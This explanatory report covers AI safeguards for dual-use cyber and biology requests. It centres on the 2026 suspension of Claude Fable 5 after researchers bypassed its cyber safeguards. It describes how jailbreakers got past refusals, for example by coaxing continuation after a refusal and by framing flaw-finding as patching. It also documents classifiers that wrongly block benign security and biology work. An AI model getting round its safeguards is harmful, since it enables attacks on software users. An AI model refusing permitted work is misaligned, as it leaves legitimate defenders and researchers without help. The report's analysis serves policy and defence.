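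The clearest evidence that patching converges would come from equally skilled testers attacking successive versions with the same access and time, while the developer kept the false-positive rate constant. If it did converge, the testers would need more and more hours to find each universal jailbreak, and old bypasses would rarely work again.

Anthropic's published results come close to this but are mixed. The number of serious weaknesses per query fell with each new design, but the time needed to find them did not rise steadily. Testers needed an average of 33 hours for each of the five they found in the cascade, and 30 hours for the only one they found in the final system. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that no earlier system had lasted as long before its first serious weakness appeared. This counts in the final system's favour, but it is based on one discovery.

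Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to collect reports, coordinate repairs and publish how often jailbreaks appear in each model, how severe they are and how long companies take to fix them. Repair time is the most important of these figures if new bypasses keep appearing despite patches. If attackers find a new bypass every 30 days and the developer takes three days to fix each one, the model is exposed 10% of the time. If the developer also takes nine days to learn of each bypass, exposure rises to 40%, and faster reporting would then help more than faster repairs.

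## Why did a bypass report take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026?

The US government ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 from foreign nationals on the model's fourth day on sale. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched Fable off for everyone for nearly three weeks. The main dates are well documented, but it is much less clear how dangerous the bypass was, or whether it was the government's only reason for acting.

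| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| Soon after release | Pliny the Liberator claims to have broken Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic denies it |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells senior officials about a bypass |
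| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Two claims within days of release

Pliny, the pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

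Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a method that leaves the separate classifiers working. If so, Pliny got past one layer of safeguards without obtaining dangerous help. The answers that did not come from Fable may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that handles blocked requests. Only Anthropic could check its records, so outsiders had to rely on its account of which model had answered.

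Amazon's finding had more serious consequences. Its researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the research at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They also needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing patches.

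The safeguard had relied on distinguishing searches for flaws from ordinary work on code. That distinction is weak because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it.

Anthropic's first public description, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), was milder than its later one. The statement, published on 12 June, mentions "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but no exploit code, which the company disclosed on 30 June. Amazon does not appear to have published the research, so the public knows it mainly through Anthropic and an expert Anthropic consulted.

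Neither claim should have been a complete surprise. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that Fable's own model card described a bypass by Britain's AISI. The institute had developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably did not consider AISI's technique universal.

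### From a phone call to an order

*The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for *Fortune* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass first. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call he had scheduled with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Sources familiar with Amazon said Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

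It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

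Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also raised concerns, calling senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) goes further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Neither report names the five or describes what they found. Independent evidence from them of a broader bypass would strengthen the government's case considerably, but nobody has made such evidence public.

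An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### What the order required

The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the US, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company's other models stayed online.

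The government did not publish the letter at the time, but two news agencies saw copies. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger but did not explain how the bypass increased it. Anthropic also said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

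The legal basis was untested. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter: the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its power to require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user.

Both grounds depended on treating online access to a model as an export. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. However, Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. There was no precedent for using that worry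 to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case once access returned, so the lawsuit did not settle whether the department had acted within its powers.

### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

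David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He also said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the bypass.

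*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a less clear-cut version from officials who spoke to Politico. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything.

These accounts may describe the same conversations. Officials who wanted the model offline within hours could reasonably take a request for time as a refusal. A company that had received no technical details could just as reasonably think it had only asked a question. Several other claims rest on one side's word:

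| Claim | Whose account it is | What the other side says, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The government tested Fable before release and approved it | A person close to Anthropic, quoted by Reuters | Officials do not appear to have confirmed this publicly |
| Anthropic brushed off the first warnings | A source familiar with the calls, quoted by Fox Business | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
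| Anthropic told officials that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | An official, quoted by Fox Business | A source close to Anthropic says there was no retreat and that executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings, leaving officials with "proof" | A White House official, quoted by Cai and Haslett | The agency's assessment is not public |

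The claim about prior approval matters most because, if the government had tested Fable and cleared it for release, the order was a reversal, and officials would need to explain what they had learned since. Axios' source made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and had heard no objection. Not objecting is different from approving, especially since the executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary process.

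### How dangerous was the bypass?

The argument for caution starts from Anthropic's own judgement that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. Anthropic relied on Fable's safeguards to contain the same abilities. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, argues that if people can easily bypass those safeguards, Fable could pose the kind of national security risk that would justify intervention in other technologies. Sacks said more bluntly that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious.

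This argument can hold even if Amazon's demonstration was harmless, because when a safeguard fails within days of launch, nobody yet knows what else the same technique can do. One official also told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat as Fable because none exceeded the level of capability that Mythos had reached.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker public models matched Fable's results in the company's tests and the technique had reached only into the safety margin. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass, so recalling models over such bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

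Anthropic accepted that a bypass had occurred but thought it unimportant. Moussouris disagreed with the government more fundamentally, because she did not think the behaviour was a bypass. In her view, the model had simply found a flaw, repaired it and tested the repair, as defenders constantly need to do. She said that developers could not remove this ability without making their models worse at defence.

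As Kahn points out, though, the model had to find the flaws before it could generate the fixes, so an attacker could use the same process to discover them. Moussouris's argument is strongest as a criticism of Anthropic's policy. If a user gets an answer to a type of request that the company decided to block, the safeguard has failed, even if the company should have allowed the request.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other companies' models could do similar reviews. The letter is useful evidence about what security teams were already doing with AI. Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report, however, so their letter is weak evidence about it. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had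 read the report.

Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match what Fable did in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what Fable might have done on harder problems with the same technique. Some of the flaws were also publicly known, so the models may have seen descriptions of them in training.

Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment that could test whether the bypass unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without being told where the flaw was, one group would look for it using Fable with Amazon's technique, and other groups would use the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better than the others, the bypass had not unlocked those abilities. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published such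 a test.

The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of the demonstration, but it does not show how far the technique could have gone. Officials had less information on 12 June than outsiders do now, unless the NSA's review was more thorough than anyone has disclosed. That uncertainty could justify a short pause to run the missing tests, but it is harder to see why it justified an open-ended order affecting every foreign user.

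### Reasons that had little to do with Fable's safeguards

The order also covered Mythos 5, which the bypass alone doesn't easily explain. Mythos was available only to vetted partners and already had looser safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave those partners little they didn't already have. Officials may have restricted both products because they share a model, but they had also been worrying about who could use Mythos.

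Herrera and Nolan, summarising a Washington Post report on that dispute, write that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, that would receive Mythos through Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The government approved the list, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

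According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. If that is right, Amazon's warning gave officials an occasion to do what part of the government already wanted. It would also explain why they chose export controls, which govern who receives a technology and are poorly suited to getting a classifier fixed.

Semafor, a news site, also cited unnamed sources on the government's suspicions about China, but other outlets differ in how they summarise its report. Nolan writes that officials suspected a China-linked group of having already used Amazon's bypass, while Tom's Hardware writes that they suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Use of the bypass would mean that attackers were exploiting Fable's weakness, whereas access to Mythos could have resulted from a failure of vetting or account security. Semafor could not establish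 what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the bypass.

Politics may also have contributed. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls.

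Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models might sometimes be warranted, but that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also reports that he called on Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving such models. Public information does not establish what the officials' motives were.

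### How Fable came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June.

The government made its first concession on 26 June, and it applied to Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote in a letter that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to the letter, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The more dangerous configuration therefore returned before the public one, which makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who had access.

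Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well the classifier handles altered versions, which are usually harder to block.

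Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that identified the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Someone who repeated Amazon's work after the fix might therefore get much the same answers from Opus. The new classifier adds security only if the technique could have made Fable produce something that Opus cannot, and Anthropic says it found no sign of this.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If its researchers thought this of the original safeguards, their view weakens part of the department's case for the order. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's summary against CAISI's results because, according to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told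 CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

Amazon also endorsed the repair. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote that its red team had helped improve Fable's protections and that the new version gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities. The endorsement is somewhat credible because Amazon had reported the problem, but Amazon also sells access to Fable and owns part of Anthropic. Herzog did not discuss how serious the original bypass was.

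Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase in its announcement. It said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false positives. Moussouris had predicted this outcome, and argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the change would hurt organisations that could never qualify for Mythos, while attackers carried on with other models.

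The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, subject to conditions, and Fable returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who reported on Lutnick's letter for Reuters, write that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

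### What changed afterwards

Anthropic promised selected government partners early access to both its models and their safeguards, and its technical staff will help with the testing. The company also committed computing power to government research and said it would share its threat reports with officials before publishing them.

Anthropic also said it would quickly investigate significant bypasses found after release, notify the appropriate officials, and let the government test the fixes. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for bypass reports 24 hours a day. For bypasses in the most severe class on its proposed severity scale, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

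These measures address part of what went wrong in June. Officials who get a technical report directly from the developer are less likely to depend on a phone call from another company's chief executive. But the promises are voluntary, and Anthropic called for regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer. It had said on 12 June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

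On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, and delayed a wider release at the government's request. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that officials had cybersecurity concerns similar to those behind the Fable order. Unlike that order, the request came before the model's public release, and no bypass report appears to have prompted it.

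OpenAI complied but said it did not believe this kind of process should "become the long-term default". Like Anthropic, it said it was working with officials on a repeatable procedure. Moussouris also saw a danger that US developers would make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid coming under export controls themselves.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, warned that the episode might also make AI companies less transparent with the government about their models. A developer that expects to lose weeks of sales over a minor bypass has a reason not to disclose one. Outside testers may also hesitate to report a weakness if defenders could lose access to the model as a result.

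CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. The response would then match the risk, from a patch to identity checks or, in the worst cases, a shutdown. The process would have to work quickly, since only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the order.

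## What do the restrictions cost legitimate users, and does vetted access help?

Safeguards hinder legitimate users in two ways. A classifier may wrongly flag harmless work as an attack, or it may correctly apply a rule that also covers legitimate work, such as testing a client's defences with the client's permission. Better classifiers reduce the errors but don't help the tester, who needs a different rule or an exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI offer exemptions through vetted access.

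### What security teams lose

Early users of Claude Fable 5 ran into both problems. When Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests how well AI models can hack, ran it against unfamiliar targets, the system sent all 181 offensive steps to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic intended that result, because its rules block penetration testing on the public model. But Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that the system also sent routine defensive work to the weaker model, including incident response and forensics.

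The problem is older than Fable. In late May, the writer of the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for help analysing a worm that targeted Claude Code's own users. The tool refused and pointed to Anthropic's verification programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' leading models.

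There seems to be no public figure for how often safeguards block security staff. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, just under 5% of sessions, is an average over all users, so the rate among specialists could be much higher. For example, if 8% of all sessions were specialists working on security or biology, and every block occurred in those sessions, an overall block rate of 4% would mean that half of the specialists' sessions were affected.

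Test scores give another measure of how the safeguards affect legitimate work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. The two products share a model, so the safeguards probably explain much of the gap, though some of it may be chance. On a separate test of computer use, Fable scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

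OpenAI warned before GPT-6 Astra's launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They might slow or stop legitimate defensive work, long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If the monitor for misbehaving agents pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

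### What biologists lose

Silicon Canals reported that, at launch, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model when asked to explain what prions are (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic's August update fixed many of these everyday cases, but the company acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic argues that harmless and harmful work in this field can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

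Professional biologists may lose a lot because of the restrictions. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. But these figures don't measure how much a blocked user loses, because Anthropic's announcement gives no comparable result for Opus 5, the model that handles Fable's blocked biology requests.

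Anthropic defends the broad launch restrictions by arguing that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. That is a good argument for a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker the longer professional researchers have to wait for access.

### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic's cyber policy sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, based mainly on how much each kind of work helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic published the list in July 2026 to describe what it intends its classifiers to do, and warned that the list may change.

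Even some *prohibited* work has legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise hiding from security software and copying data out of a network, to test whether their own systems would detect it. It blocks these requests anyway because the techniques can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

*High-risk dual use*, such as penetration testing and bug bounty hunting, deliberately imitates an attack. According to Anthropic, only the user's identity and authorisation distinguish legitimate work from harmful work.

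*Low-risk dual use* tends to favour defenders, though the safety margin still catches a large share of it. Anthropic does not intend to block *benign use*, which includes incident response, so by that standard the downgrades Lee reported were mistakes. Benign use also includes taking malware apart to see how it works, but debugging or modifying malware is prohibited. An analyst and a malware author may show the model the same code, and the classifier has to infer what each intends to do with it.

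### How the boundary moved

| Date in 2026 | Change for users of the public model |
|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology queries and high-risk cyber work blocked |
| July | Fable 5 returns from its suspension with an extra cyber classifier, which flags more harmless coding work |
| August | A retrained classifier cuts biology fallbacks by about 85% |
| September | Fable 5.1 allows searches for flaws in source code |
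| November | Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 |

The September change to the cyber rules was the largest. Fable 5's rule let users look for flaws that other widely available models could find, but not for those that only Fable could find. That is difficult to enforce, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

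Fable 5.1's rule depends mainly on whether the user gives the model source code or a compiled program. Anyone may search source code for flaws, but the system still blocks the same search in compiled programs, and it still blocks exploit development. It is unclear whether it also still blocks searches for the hardest-to-find flaws in source code. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 allows source code searches at every access level, but also that it blocks the high-risk group, which in July included flaws that other models could not easily find.

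Anthropic also tested how often Fable 5.1 blocks routine defensive work. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of two older models' cyber-related traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. A defender doing routine work might therefore get fewer interruptions from a less capable model.

Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. It also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction came from allowing work it had previously restricted, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy alone.

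If the September and November reductions applied to the same work, Fable 5.2 would block 16% as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4). For biology, the August and November figures give 9% (0.15 × 0.6). These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the changes on different mixtures of products. Pogorelec notes that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research tasks, so many professionals still need vetted access.

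### Who can get looser safeguards

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two cyber access schemes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos, while the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a larger programme with three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), has two tiers.

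| Access | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity, planned work, account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Professional record, permission for tests, tighter security | Penetration testing and exploit development |
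| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank-transfer networks |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences | Life-science professionals | Not set out in the September announcement | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Identity, trustworthiness, planned use | Fewer refusals on selected models, mostly older ones |
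| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | As for Blue, plus eligibility for advanced testing | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised cyber models |

The checks vary widely between tiers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews within two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

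Vetted users still face limits. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Members may use the programme only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Most must also let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse.

Approval doesn't end false positives either. In a September letter to an approved user, Anthropic (2026) explained how to report a suspected mistake for review. Some tasks that Defense Access is supposed to unlock, including incident response, are also on Anthropic's list of benign work that should need no permission. The overlap suggests that Anthropic expects its public safeguards to keep blocking some of this work by mistake.

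At OpenAI, approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak and the user switches it on for a request. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI keeps some safeguards even at the Red tier, does not exempt members from data retention by default, and forbids them to pass access on to customers. Its specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

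OpenAI has become more restrictive as its models have improved. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them. At the time, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals. Individuals can still apply for Daybreak Blue, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, keeps its standard safeguards at that tier. Loosening them requires Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Even with the older GPT-6 Astra, Blue now reduces refusals only for users in organisations approved for Red.

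Anthropic, by contrast, has widened access. It limited Mythos to a small set of partners in April, but freelance researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work.

Vetted access in biology is newer. Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September, when IntuitionLabs described it as invite-only. By November, organisations could apply. The programme loosens the biology restrictions for professional research and development and leaves the other safeguards in place.

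### Does vetted access help?

The argument for vetting is that it gives the developer evidence about the sender that the text of a dual-use request doesn't provide. The developer can then loosen the rules for vetted users without loosening them for everyone.

Vetted users have found many flaws so far. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical ones by early summer, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report, puts the total at more than 100,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July.

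These totals don't show how many flaws the partners would have found without Mythos. Anthropic made a better comparison by testing whether models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Access to the strongest model therefore seems to help, but a team with an unrestricted Opus model could already do most of this work.

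Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and experts told Todd (*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*) that repairs remain the bottleneck. If a team can repair 50 flaws a month, raising its monthly discoveries from 100 to 200 makes its backlog grow by 150 a month instead of 50. Access to the model needs to come with help writing, checking and installing patches.

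### Small teams and foreign researchers

Small teams find it harder to prove that they are legitimate. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who works alone cannot apply for it. Individual bounty hunters can get Defense Access, but that tier doesn't cover developing exploits, which they may need to show that a flaw is real.

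Anthropic gives more people the results of the model's work without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a finished patch or an alert and cannot steer the model. For example, its Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos and suggests repairs. Customers on Enterprise plans can use it without joining the verification programme.

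Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and offers open-source projects free scans. These measures should help volunteers who maintain widely used programs, but they do little for independent penetration testers, whose job is to direct the attack.

Nationality has been another barrier. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners. International access had been broader in June, when NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had reportedly received the earlier Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

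The October programme looks more open because Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards as proof of identity. But the US government still takes part in every Specialized Access review. An electricity company outside the US may reasonably hesitate to describe its weak points in an application that US officials will read.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

Vetting gives AI companies considerable power over who can do security work with the best tools. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI considers both whether applicants are trustworthy and how much they can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a criterion that favours well-known organisations. Neither company appears to offer an appeal to anyone outside the company.

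Both companies also sell security products, which creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells Claude Security and decides which other firms may build products on the same model with looser safeguards. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. That rule has a good safety reason, but it also limits potential competitors.

Vetted users also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says they accept closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. After Fable's launch, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become related issues. Anthropic has responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the records on infrastructure the customer controls and,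 by default, leaves human review to the customer. It is not yet generally available.

The main defence of letting AI companies decide who gets access is that somebody has to, and the alternatives are also flawed. A company that gives everyone access cannot protect the public from the model's most dangerous uses, but withholding it entirely leaves defenders with weaker tools. Government control is also risky, as the order that took Fable offline showed. Published criteria make the companies' decisions less arbitrary, and Anthropic's are fairly specific. An independent appeals process would help further, especially for applicants who compete with the company that rejected them.

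### Stolen and misused accounts

Someone who steals a verified account may not need a bypass, and the risk of theft grows with the number of users. If each user has a 0.5% chance a year of losing control of their account, an organisation with 75 users has about a 31% chance of at least one stolen account in a year (1 − 0.995⁷⁵), compared with about 12% for one with 25 users. This is a good reason for Anthropic's lower seat limit in its most permissive tier, although Defense Access has no default limit for organisations.

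Anthropic also requires stronger security from members with more access. Red Team members need company-controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins and stop allowing long-lived access keys, which a thief could keep using for months. However, organisations attest to many of these controls themselves, so an applicant could exaggerate.

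If a genuine employee misuses access, the companies depend on monitoring and the remaining blocks. Anthropic also advises organisations to give most security staff Defense Access and reserve the higher tiers for those whose work requires them, so that one dishonest or careless employee can do less damage.

### Moving to less protected models

Users who find the safeguards too disruptive can switch to other models. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions. The complaint is plausible, but Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, and his users may not be typical.

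Attackers can also switch to other models, but Anthropic can reply that they lose some ability by doing so, at least until those models catch up. Defenders who switch also lose some ability, and they may send confidential code to a service that protects it less well.

If professionals know about vetted access and approval is quick, it gives them a reason to keep using a model. It does much less for an ordinary programmer whose debugging sets off a cyber classifier twice a week. That programmer is unlikely to apply to a security programme and may never learn that it exists, so the model's developer can keep them as a user only by reducing the classifier's false positives.
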